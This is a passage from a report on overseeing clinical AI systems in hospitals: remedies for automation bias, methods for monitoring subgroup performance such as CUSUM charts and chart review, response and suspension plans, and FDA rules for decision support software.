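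This is reassuring but does not refute the earlier study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall reported in 2025, although the two studies counted different growths. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The system also did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it.

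Other trials had conflicting results about who benefits. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, found a significant gain among experts (from 47.3% to 59.9%) but not among less experienced doctors. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* found no significant gain in adenoma detection for either group. If skill loss comes from reliance, it probably varies just as much between clinics.

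A clinic could protect its doctors' skills by having them work without the system on some days. But at the rates in the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors would then find polyps in about eight fewer patients per 100 examinations.

### What the remedies cost

All the proposed remedies take time. The table uses invented but plausible assumptions for a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day at five minutes each, with the system's finding on screen from the start.

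| Remedy | Assumed extra work | Extra minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement first | One minute per scan to compare the two findings | 60 |
| Second reader for every scan | 60 scans at five minutes | 300 |
| Second reader for the riskiest tenth | 6 scans at five minutes | 30 |
| Abstention on unfamiliar cases | 3 scans that each need five more minutes | 15 |
| Planted test errors | 2 extra scans | 10 |
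| Training | 20 hours, spread over a year's 220 working days | 5 |
| Warnings only about suspected mistakes | 3 warnings at three minutes | 9 |

Forming a judgement before seeing the output should keep the clinician from anchoring on it. AuntMinnie reports that Bernstein's team expects this to improve accuracy, but they present it as a theoretical benefit. The juror experiment did not measure anyone's reading of a scan. The dermatologists had to answer before seeing the advice and seldom changed their minds afterwards, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so it's unclear how much the order mattered.

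The case for having clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the system's prompts is stronger when the danger is that the system will fail to flag something. In the eye-tracking study of mammograms, on-screen prompts made readers much less likely to find the cancers the system had missed. A reader who searches the whole image before turning on the prompts should find about as many of these cancers as an unaided reader, as long as she doesn't rush the first search because she knows the prompts will follow.

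A second reviewer helps less when both people find the same error plausible. Clinicians missed 73% of the wrong abbreviation expansions in discharge drafts. If two reviewers each missed that share independently, 53% would still get through. In practice the figure would be higher, because a false history of a lung clot that seems plausible to one doctor will tend to seem plausible to the next.

The MASAI trial of breast screening suggests a better use of the second reader. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading, and that 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

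A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the 44% cut in reading came from using second readings only where they were most likely to matter. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Because the system's score determines who gets a second reading, if scores became too low for one subgroup, those women would lose their second reader as well as an accurate first opinion.

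Abstention means that the system withholds its output when a case looks unfamiliar. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a planned prostate scan reader that sends uncertain images to a radiologist. The paper is a case study of a design, not a trial. Abstentions help the clinician see which patients need her full attention, which she cannot learn from an accuracy figure for all patients.

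Abstention works only if the system can detect when its predictions are unreliable. A falsely high oxygen reading from a patient with dark skin looks like an ordinary healthy reading, so the system would have no reason to abstain. When Bilionis and colleagues tested abstention in children with diabetes, the system withheld predictions more often for those in lower-income households. Those patients would get more of the clinician's attention if she had time, but otherwise they would get less help overall.

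Airport security software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of some bags, and the screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. Planting errors in a hospital's drafted statements might similarly help the hypothetical clinician who checked only 7 of 1,000 statements and caught 2 of the 10 errors.

Suppose the hospital adds 40 false statements. If the clinician goes back to checking everything that seems odd to her, she checks about 80 statements. Thirty are wrong, which is often enough to keep her looking. She catches 6 of the 10 real errors instead of 2. At one minute per check, catching the four additional errors takes about 73 more minutes, or 18 minutes each.

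The hospital would also learn, without waiting for real errors, that she catches about 60% of planted ones, give or take 15 percentage points. It could plant some in the summaries of patients who need an interpreter to find out whether she reads those as carefully. But the estimate holds for real errors only if the planted ones are equally plausible, and the software has to remove every planted error before anyone can act on it. This is an argument by analogy, and only a trial in clinical work could show whether the benefit justifies the time and risk.

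Training requires few resources per day, but the evidence that it works is weak, and deliberate errors still misled the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Training also cannot fix a lack of time. *Beyond Automation* argues that clinicians need time, authority and access to information to challenge an output, or the process "may remain substantively machine-led".

### Systems that stay silent until they suspect a mistake

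In another design, the clinician decides first, and the system then checks her decision and warns her only if it detects a possible mistake. She does not have to review a stream of correct outputs, and she cannot anchor on advice she hasn't seen.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a decision support system with OpenAI. A language model read the clinician's notes during the visit and gave a green, yellow or red signal, and only a red signal interrupted the clinician. Korom and colleagues' 2025 study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with and without the system. Physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the system.

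This study provides some of the better evidence that a language model can improve decisions in ordinary practice, because the patients were real and the clinicians were doing their normal work. Its main weaknesses are that OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, and that the raters judged written records, so a warning could have appeared to improve care when it only led the clinician to write a fuller note. The study did not find a significant difference in how many patients later said they felt no better.

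If most of such a system's warnings are false, clinicians will dismiss them as they dismiss drug alerts. If the warnings are usually right, clinicians may treat the absence of a warning as proof that they made no mistake. That absence would be misleading for a subgroup in which the system recognises fewer mistakes.

### Giving clinicians less to review

Many hospitals try to make review more serious by requiring a written reason for an override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that this requirement and ranking alerts by severity have worked only in single-site studies. Requiring a reason makes sense for severe drug alerts, where the danger is that clinicians dismiss them without thinking. But when clinicians nearly always accept the findings of an image-reading system, the requirement adds work to rejecting a finding,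 while the danger is accepting one without thinking. Hospitals might do better to ask clinicians to explain a random few of the findings they accept.

Removing poor alerts is the one remedy that gives time back. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant. It withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%, to about 12. If the redesign kept all of the significant alerts, about a third of the remaining 12 would matter, compared with one in twelve before. At one minute each, proper review would take 12 minutes per admission instead of 48. (The redesign may also have removed some alerts that mattered, which the description does not address.)

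According to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment*, effective oversight requires that the clinician know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene. The nurse in the sepsis case had the knowledge but lacked the authority, which a passing physician supplied. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that hospitals specify in advance who reviews an output, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it.

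The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar short-term proposal from legal scholar Nicholson Price, who would give clinicians clear, limited tasks. For example, a hospital might ask a nurse to confirm that the vital signs behind an alert are correct, but not to judge whether the model is fair. In the long term, Price wants regulators to evaluate some systems as tools that work without constant supervision by clinicians.

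Systems have already been tried without a specialist's review for a few narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system screened the eyes of 900 people with diabetes and gave its results without a specialist checking the images. It found 87.2% of those with the eye disease it was designed to detect and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed in advance with the American regulator. The system had to meet those targets alone because nobody could count on a doctor to catch its errors.

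## What should monitoring check, and what should trigger action?

The eye-screening system met its targets in a single trial, but a hospital that uses a system for years has to test it repeatedly. It can do so at five points between the input data and the patient's outcome.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing values, new devices, changed codes | Whether the change makes the system less accurate |
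| Outputs | A rise or fall in one subgroup's alerts | Whether the alerts are right |
| Performance | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration | Errors in cases whose outcome nobody recorded |
| Clinician's response | Whether clinicians correct wrong outputs | Errors that the reviewers also miss |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients do better with the system | Which step failed if they don't |

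The checks on inputs and outputs can give results within days or weeks. The other three provide more information about what happens to patients, but for a small subgroup they can take months or years.

### Inputs

In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 inpatients a quarter, a new admission form recorded less about patients who need an interpreter. A quarterly test of sensitivity would have taken more than six quarters on average to raise an alarm. Counting empty fields would have been much faster. About 60 patients who need an interpreter arrive each week, so if the share with no recorded symptoms rises from 10% to 30%, the weekly count rises from about 6 to 18.

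The hospital has to make such counts separately for each subgroup. It should also track which devices took the measurements, which diagnosis codes appear and how often doctors order each test, because some models treat a missing test as a sign of low risk. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a possible deadlock in which the software rates a patient as low risk because she has had few tests, and the reassured clinician then delays ordering more.

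Monitoring should also check that the system is running, because a system that has stopped working can look the same to a nurse as one that has found nothing wrong. *From compute to care* reports that CHARTwatch, an early warning system at a Canadian hospital, was down for 52.5 of its first 14,016 hours, including 32.5 hours of unplanned downtime.

Input checks cannot detect a wrong value that looks normal, such as a falsely high oxygen reading. They also raise alarms about harmless changes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared input alarms with measured accuracy, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital group in Ontario. The software compared recent X-rays and the model's outputs for them with earlier X-rays and outputs. It detected a shift, after a delay, when COVID-19 arrived, but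 the model's average AUC for 14 findings hardly changed.

The shift may still have been harmful, because an average over 14 findings may not show how well a model performs on a new disease. Kore and colleagues found that scores for single findings were more sensitive to change than averages. But a hospital that suspended the model because of the input alarm would have done so even though no loss of accuracy had been measured.

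Whether the alarms went off also depended heavily on which patient group changed and how many X-rays were available. In simulations with 4,000 X-rays in each set, the software detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in inpatients or patients over 65 only when they reached 30%. With 500 X-rays, it did not detect even large increases in the share of men. A subgroup with 800 patients a quarter would need more than a year to supply 4,000 X-rays, so the absence of an input alarm is weak evidence that a small group has not changed.

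Other input changes do reduce accuracy. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites research in which a change in how staff measured a predictor made models miscalibrated in nine real examples. It is therefore sensible to respond to an input alarm by measuring performance sooner than planned, as Kore and colleagues also recommend.

### Outputs

The alert rate, the share of patients who set off an alert, would have shown the surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020 within days, but it is nearly useless for detecting missed cases. In the interpreter example, the system raises about 64 alerts a quarter for the subgroup, 51 of them false. When sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, the total drops only to about 62.

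A hospital can monitor a language model by asking it the same set of test questions every month. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that difference may be random variation between runs, so the hospital should also ask each question several times on the same day. If some questions describe patients who differ only in one characteristic, such as language, the hospital can also check whether a change affects one group more.

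### Performance in each subgroup

Monitoring should compare accuracy across clinical groups as well as the usual groups of race, sex and age, because clinical groups can differ more. *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.869 for medical patients and 0.677 for surgical patients. Patients with missing information should also count as a group. *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model* (Byrd, 2023) tested the Epic index and found that bias measures were 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

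Comparing groups with each other is not enough, because some gaps follow from how common a condition is. *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* gives results for 337,552 people in London. Its regression implies that among women under 49 with hypertension in the most deprived areas, the model flagged about 39% of Asian women and 9% of White women. Among Asian women of 65 or over in the same areas, it flagged more than 99% of those with hypertension, but also more than 99% of those without it. (These figures assume, as the regression does, that the effects of age and ethnicity simply multiply.)

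A minimum performance level for each age group works better than an alarm triggered by any gap between groups, which would sound constantly for this model. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, proposes that hospitals set such a minimum for every subgroup in advance and not use a system for a subgroup that falls below it. None of the studies it reviewed had set one.

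A hospital applying a floor has to consider the confidence interval as well as the estimate. Suppose the floor for sensitivity is 70% and the system flagged 42 of 64 cases in the subgroup last year. The estimate is 66%, but the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 76%, so the hospital can't tell whether the system meets the floor. A hospital that acts only on proven failures would treat this as a pass, and for a very small group it would do so every year. The monitoring plan should state what happens while the result is undecided, for example that staff check these patients more often.

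Calibration uses every patient's predicted risk, including that of patients below the alert threshold. If the system predicts 64 cases a year in the subgroup and 70 occur, chance could easily explain the difference, but 90 would be too many to attribute to chance. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which the calibration of seven acute kidney injury models declined over nine years while their AUCs stayed stable.

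Positive predictive value is easy to calculate, because staff soon learn what happened to the patients who set off alerts. But successful treatment distorts it, and sensitivity too.

### Reviewing patients who set off no alert

If doctors look for a condition mainly in flagged patients, the record will contain few of the cases the system missed. Research on thyroid nodules has a similar problem. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that datasets limited to patients who had every test may leave out low-risk nodules, for which avoiding a biopsy matters most.

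One remedy is for reviewers to read the charts of randomly chosen patients who set off no alert. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, they need about this many charts:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If the system misses a problem in about 1% of unflagged patients, estimating that rate to within 1 percentage point requires reviewing 380 charts. Estimating it to within half a point requires about 1,520, or 250 hours of work at ten minutes per chart. A hospital that only wants to rule out a high rate can review fewer. If 300 random charts contain no missed case, the true rate is probably below 1%.

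Random review is a poor way to detect a moderate decline in a small group. In the interpreter example, the share of unflagged patients with a missed case rises from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Reviewers would need about 3,900 charts to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, which is more than five quarters' worth of unflagged patients in the subgroup.

A hospital can make better use of its chart reviews by concentrating on patients who scored just below the threshold. Suppose the top fifth of the 738 unflagged patients, ranked by score, contains four fifths of the missed cases. Reviewing all 148 of those charts and every tenth chart from the rest takes 207 reviews, and each missed case found among the rest counts as ten in the estimate. The hospital should still sample patients with low scores, because a system that has become unreliable for a subgroup may give that subgroup's sickest patients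 very low scores.

Chart review also cannot find an infection that nobody tested for. For conditions like this, the hospital would have to offer the test to a random sample of unflagged patients.

### Does the clinician correct wrong outputs?

Many hospitals can easily count how often clinicians accept an output or edit a draft, but they can't tell from these counts whether review works. The table below illustrates why, using invented data for groups of 100 outputs each.

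| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs the clinician corrected | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Right outputs the clinician changed | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Outputs edited | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of wrong outputs corrected | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs left in place | 2 | 8 | 21 |

The three groups have identical edit counts and acceptance rates, but patients in group 3 are left with ten times as many errors as those in group 1.

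Acceptance rates by subgroup can still show where to investigate. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* recommends tracking them by patient group and by clinicians' seniority, to find out whether staff trust the system more for some patients than for others. If clinicians override 20% of outputs for one group and 5% for another, someone should find out why, which requires reviewing whether the outputs were right.

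To measure correction, the hospital needs to record three things for the same patient: the clinician's judgement before seeing the output, the output, and the final decision. A reviewer later establishes what the right answer was, from the patient's outcome, a further test or the full chart. The combinations have different meanings:

| Initial judgement | Output | Final decision | What happened |
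|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted the error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The output misled the clinician |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Clinician and system both erred |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The output helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician rejected good advice |

Without a record of the clinician's judgement before seeing the output, the hospital could not tell whether the system misled the clinician or the clinician would have made the same mistake alone. If outputs mislead clinicians about patients in one subgroup, the hospital could hide them until the clinician has decided. If the system and clinicians tend to make the same error, hiding the output won't help, and the clinician needs another source of information, such as a further test.

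The records can also be used to test directly whether the system is useful for a subgroup. It probably helps if final decisions are right more often than initial judgements, and it does harm if they are right less often, even if its AUC is high.

Staff can supply such judgements during clinical work. In *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues compared a model's predictions with physicians' and nurses' predictions about real patients. A hospital could ask staff for a quick estimate in one in twenty cases, chosen at random. For an early warning system, the sample has to include patients without an alert, because otherwise it would miss cases in which the lack of an alert reassured a worried nurse.

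If clinicians correct about 50% of wrong outputs, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 wrong outputs. If 10% of outputs are wrong, reviewers have to examine about 960 outputs in each subgroup to find that many. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correction rate of 80% in one subgroup from 60% in another, they need about 80 wrong outputs from each.

Reviewers can save work by checking every case in which the clinician's initial judgement and the system's output disagree, but only a random sample of the cases in which they agree. If there are only two possible answers, a disagreement means that one of them is wrong. Reviewers should still sample the agreements because plausible errors are likely to be among them, and they should give the sampled cases extra weight.

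Asking clinicians for their judgement first may make them less likely to follow a wrong output, so the sample could overstate how well ordinary review catches errors. The hospital can check this by also reviewing final decisions in randomly chosen cases where the software did not ask for a judgement first.

### Patient outcomes and two deployed systems

A fall in deaths after a hospital introduces a system may have other causes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that before-and-after comparisons cannot separate a system's effect from trends that were already under way. A comparison group helps, and the main evaluation of CHARTwatch included one. It covered 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to other medical units without alerts, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled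 Interventions*.

*Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2025) separately examined CHARTwatch's predictions, care and outcomes by subgroup. It compared a period before deployment with one from late 2020 to mid-2022.

The system's sensitivity was broadly similar across the groups. Its specificity was lower among the oldest patients, who therefore had more false alarms, but did not differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood. Deaths in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall. The changes within individual subgroups were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few deaths in each.

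The largest change in care was among homeless patients. The share with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. Doctors may have begun having conversations they had previously neglected, as the evaluation suggests, or a high score may have made them more willing to limit treatment for these patients in particular. A reviewer would have to read the orders and the notes of the conversations to tell which explanation is right.

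Colacci and colleagues had no data on how clinicians responded to alerts, so they could not tell whether a difference in care came from the model or from the staff. Race and language data were missing or unreliable in the records, and the researchers used neighbourhood measures for race and income. Even this relatively thorough evaluation could not have detected the decline in the interpreter example.

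The CONCERN system, which predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' documentation, has stronger evidence on outcomes because it was tested in a randomised trial at four American hospitals. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* analysed the trial by patient group. The adjusted hazard ratio for death was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), meaning that patients in the intervention group died at about two thirds of the rate of those receiving usual care. Among patients whose primary language was not English, the ratio was 0.42 (0.29 to 0.61).

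Clinicians opened the system's detailed screen about equally often for patients of each sex, race, ethnicity and language, which rules out one simple form of neglect. But neither how often they opened the screen nor how often they accepted the system's advice shows whether they noticed wrong predictions.

### Detecting a change over time

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that the measure would rarely cross by chance alone. The simplest form uses only the latest result. With 16 cases a quarter and a sensitivity of 80%, the usual upper limit is eight missed cases. Seven misses in each of four successive quarters would not trigger an alarm, although together they are strong evidence of a decline.

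A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. For the same subgroup it could work like this:

1. The total starts at zero.
2. Each case the system misses adds 3 points, and each case it flags subtracts 1.
3. The total never falls below zero.
4. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit, such as 20.

At a sensitivity of 80%, five typical cases add 3 points and subtract 4, so the total tends to stay near zero. At 65%, 20 typical cases add 21 points and subtract 13, so it climbs. With 64 cases a year, the limit determines the trade-off between false alarms and delay:

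| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fall to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 years | 4 months (23 cases) |
| 15 | 4 years | 6 months (31 cases) |
| 20 | 9 years | 8 months (43 cases) |

Testing each quarter separately, with an alarm at seven misses, would also give a false alarm about every nine years but would take ten months to detect the fall. The CUSUM is faster, but it cannot make up for a shortage of cases. With twenty subgroups of this size and a limit of 20, the hospital would have a false alarm about every five months.

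*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested such charts by tracking the sensitivity of a mammogram-reading AI as the patient mix changed in simulation. It reports few false alarms and a short average delay in detection. On a ward, the delay would also depend on how fast cases arrive and how soon staff learn the outcome. *KAISEN* (2026) applied the method to fairness gaps and describes this as an initial probe, well short of a validated clinical tool.

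Sequential tests let a hospital check accumulating data as often as it likes while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a set limit. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, checking five times raises that chance to about 14%. One sequential test keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.75 for each case the system misses and by 0.81 for each case it flags. Each factor is the probability of that result at a sensitivity of 65% divided by its probability at 80%. If sensitivity is still 80%, the chance that the score ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. If sensitivity is 65% from the start, the score reaches 40 after about 65 cases on average, or one year.

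But with the sequential test, good years delay the detection of a later decline. After two years at 80%, the product would typically be about 0.001, and a decline that began then would take nearly three more years to detect. The CUSUM avoids this because its total cannot fall below zero. But it will give a false alarm if it runs long enough, whereas the sequential test probably never will.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that checks of both data and performance should be formal tests with stated thresholds. It recommends testing repeatedly as data accumulate and choosing carefully which patients' outcomes to determine, so that fewer outcomes are needed.

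Adaptive windowing doesn't require choosing a comparison period in advance. The software keeps a list of recent results and tries each way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts differ by more than chance is likely to explain, it reports a change and discards the older part. A strict version of this test would need at least 300 cases after the change to detect a fall from 80% to 65%, nearly five years' worth for the subgroup. The test is better suited to monitoring inputs, because every patient adds a data point. It would detect the rise in empty fields from 10% to 30% in about three weeks.

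The length of the window also matters when a hospital updates a model, because a short window reflects changes quickly but contains few patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients hospitalized with COVID-19, selected a window of the most recent 2,000 patients.

Partial pooling makes estimates for small groups steadier by moving each group's estimate towards the average for all groups. The estimates for the smallest groups move furthest. Suppose overall sensitivity is 80% and the true values for different groups typically lie within about 5 points of it. Pooling is then equivalent to adding 63 cases, 80% of them flagged, to each group's data. If the system flagged 42 of a group's 64 cases, the pooled estimate is (42 + 0.8 × 63) / (64 + 63) = 73%, with an interval of about 65% to 80%.

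This interval is narrower than the one from the group's own data, but pooling assumes that groups resemble each other. If the group's true sensitivity is 65%, pooling has moved the estimate away from the true value and partly hidden the decline. A hospital should therefore report both estimates and use a CUSUM on the group's own cases to raise alarms.

### Finding subgroups that nobody listed

Each of these methods needs a list of subgroups. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe AFISP, software that searches for groups in which a model does badly. They tested it on a deterioration model and 60,998 stays at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. (The model imitated one in use elsewhere, so the results do not apply to the original.)

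1. The evaluators choose the characteristics that may define a group. Here there were 91, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex and how the patient came to the hospital.
2. For each size, such as 50%, 20% or 10% of patients, the software finds the subset in which the model's expected error, given those characteristics, is highest.
3. The evaluators pick the largest subset in which performance falls below a minimum. The minimum AUC was 0.944, taken from a simpler model, and the worst 10% of patients fell below it.
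4. A second program looks for short rules that separate this subset from everyone else, such as "has anaemia and lung disease".
5. A statistical test keeps only the groups whose AUC is significantly below the minimum and whose errors are clearly larger than other patients'.

The model's AUC was 0.986 overall, but AFISP found 13 groups for which it was lower. The lowest was 0.81, for 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the groups combined two characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would not have identified those exact groups.

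Some of these gaps may not be faults in the model. Much of a high overall AUC comes from telling very sick patients apart from fairly healthy ones. Patients with acute respiratory failure, another of the 13 groups, don't offer that easy distinction, so even a good model will have a lower AUC among them. For the worst group, however, Subbaswamy and colleagues largely closed the gap by adding training data from similar patients, so the model had been making avoidable errors.

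A search of all 34,716 groups defined by one or two characteristics found 748 for which the model performed poorly, many of them overlapping. These included all the groups that AFISP found. In a simulation with one planted problem group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%. AFISP is faster when there are thousands of characteristics, and its list is short enough for someone to read.

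The search can't find a group that is absent from the data or has too few patients, and it will miss a group defined by language if language isn't among the characteristics it uses. The final tests seem to have used the same patients as the search, which favours groups for which the system performed badly partly by chance. A hospital should confirm each finding in later patients before acting on it, and can then add the group to those it checks regularly.

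### A response plan

If a hospital waits for an alarm before deciding how to respond, it will have to decide while staff disagree about whether the alarm is real. The table shows a hypothetical plan for a system that warns of patient deterioration. A hospital would need to adapt the limits.

| Trigger in any subgroup | Action |
|---|---|
| Empty fields double, or the alert rate changes by a third, for two weeks | Investigate within a week |
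| CUSUM for missed cases reaches 15 | Investigate and review extra charts |
| CUSUM reaches 20, or the cause remains unknown after a month | Warn users and name the subgroup |
| Patients are ranked well, but too many cases fall below the threshold | Change the threshold |
| Predicted and observed risks differ by more than chance can explain | Recalibrate |
| The whole interval for sensitivity is below 70%, or final decisions are less accurate than initial judgements | Suspend for the subgroup |
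| The fault affects most patients, or nobody can identify whom it affects | Suspend for all |

An investigation should begin with the data, since fixing an admission form is safer than adjusting a model to the gaps the form leaves in the data. The monitoring plan should also name a person who must respond to each alarm.

A warning has to name the patients it concerns, so that nurses know whom to check more often. It could state, for example, that "alerts may miss deterioration in patients who need an interpreter" rather than just "use clinical judgement". It is uncertain whether a specific warning works, since wrong advice has misled even physicians trained in AI.

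A lower threshold causes more false alarms, so the hospital has to decide how many it will accept. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* recommends that hospitals set acceptable targets beforehand and be ready to adjust thresholds or workflows when audits find consistent disparities.

Recalibration is usually the easiest way to correct the model itself. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies it tested and depended least on the timing of updates and the length of the data window. But recalibrating on all patients together can increase the error for a minority, so the correction has to reduce error for the subgroup that triggered the alarm.

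### The harm of suspending a useful system

Suspension looks like the cautious choice, but it can cost lives if the system works. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 patients would die without an early warning system, and that it reduces deaths as much as CONCERN did in its trial. Turning it off would then lead to about 7 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Among patients whose primary language is not English, the figure would be nearly 12, so a false alarm about that group could do the most damage to the people it was meant to protect. (The subgroup result comes from a secondary analysis, and large effects of this kind often shrink in later studies.)

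Even a genuine decline does not necessarily justify suspending the system. If the benefit is proportional to sensitivity, a fall from 80% to 65% reduces the lives saved per 1,000 from 7 to just under 6. The hospital should repair the system, but patients are better off with it in the meantime.

Suspension makes sense when the system probably does more harm than good in the subgroup. Let P be the probability that it now does net harm there, H the harm it would then do, and B its benefit if it still works. Suspending is the better choice if:

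P × H > (1 − P) × B

If B is 7 lives per 1,000 patients and H is 3, the hospital should be at least 70% sure that the system does harm before acting. If B is 3 and H is 7, 30% is enough. An alert that only sends a nurse to the bedside might be closer to the first case, and an image reader that strongly influences inexperienced clinicians might be closer to the second.

The calculation also depends on what replaces the system. A ward that returns to NEWS2 loses less than one left with no score, and staff need to know the replacement before they have to use it. The system can be suspended for one subgroup only if the software can identify the group's members. It cannot identify patients who need an interpreter if the hospital has not recorded that need.

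A suspended system can keep calculating scores without showing them to anyone. Clinicians then cannot act on its alerts, so treatment prompted by those alerts does not distort the outcomes, and the hospital can measure the system's accuracy more reliably than when it was in use. That measurement is a sound basis for deciding when to switch the system back on.

### After every update

According to Davis and colleagues, current practice is to monitor and update a model for the whole patient population. Their own updates left some gaps between groups, so a hospital should repeat the subgroup checks after every update, including when a vendor updates a language model and the hospital itself changes nothing. Guan and colleagues warn that a model trained on new data can lose what it had learned about rare conditions or particular subgroups.

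The most efficient check is to run the old and new versions on the same past patients and compare the cases on which they disagree, since only those cases help determine which version is better. Suppose the versions disagree on ten of the subgroup's 64 cases from last year. If the new version detects nine of the ten and the old version detects one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but if the split is six to four, these cases are not enough to tell which version is better.

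The hospital should also count the patients who would lose an alert under the new version, and reviewers can read their charts before it goes into use. The CUSUM for each subgroup then has to restart from zero, with points that reflect the new version's expected sensitivity.

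## Who is required to monitor, and how much monitoring takes place?

At the end of 2026, no general US federal rule requires hospitals or vendors to keep measuring a system's accuracy in each patient subgroup, or to find out how often clinicians correct its errors. US requirements depend largely on whether a system legally counts as a medical device. European law comes closer to requiring this monitoring, but its main AI duties for medical devices do not apply until August 2028.

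### Software outside device law

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
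4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The latest official guidance on these criteria is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January. Drug interaction warnings and software that helps staff assemble discharge papers can qualify. Sepsis alerts cannot, nor can alerts that detect deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. One reason is that clinicians who must act urgently are unlikely to have time to check the basis for an alert. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under such pressure.

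Whether the FDA oversees prediction software as a device can depend on the time frame of the prediction. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking status, blood pressure and blood test results. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device.

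For software that relies on the exemption, the FDA recommends a plain description of the data and validation results, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their own patients and see in which sub-populations performance is untested or varies widely. It also recommends that the output identify missing inputs. These are only recommendations, and developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways. The data and validation results also come from before the system went into use, so they cannot show a later decline.

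Software can meet the fourth criterion if a professional is able to review its recommendations, even if professionals skip the review or miss errors during it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but physicians could pass a test of whether they understand the software and still miss its plausible errors. A drafted discharge summary that linked every statement to its source might well meet the criterion, and the wrong expansion of "PE" would still go unnoticed.

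The FDA regards software that alerts clinicians to patient deterioration as a medical device, yet Epic's widely used deterioration index still had no FDA clearance in 2024.

### What the FDA asks of devices after authorisation

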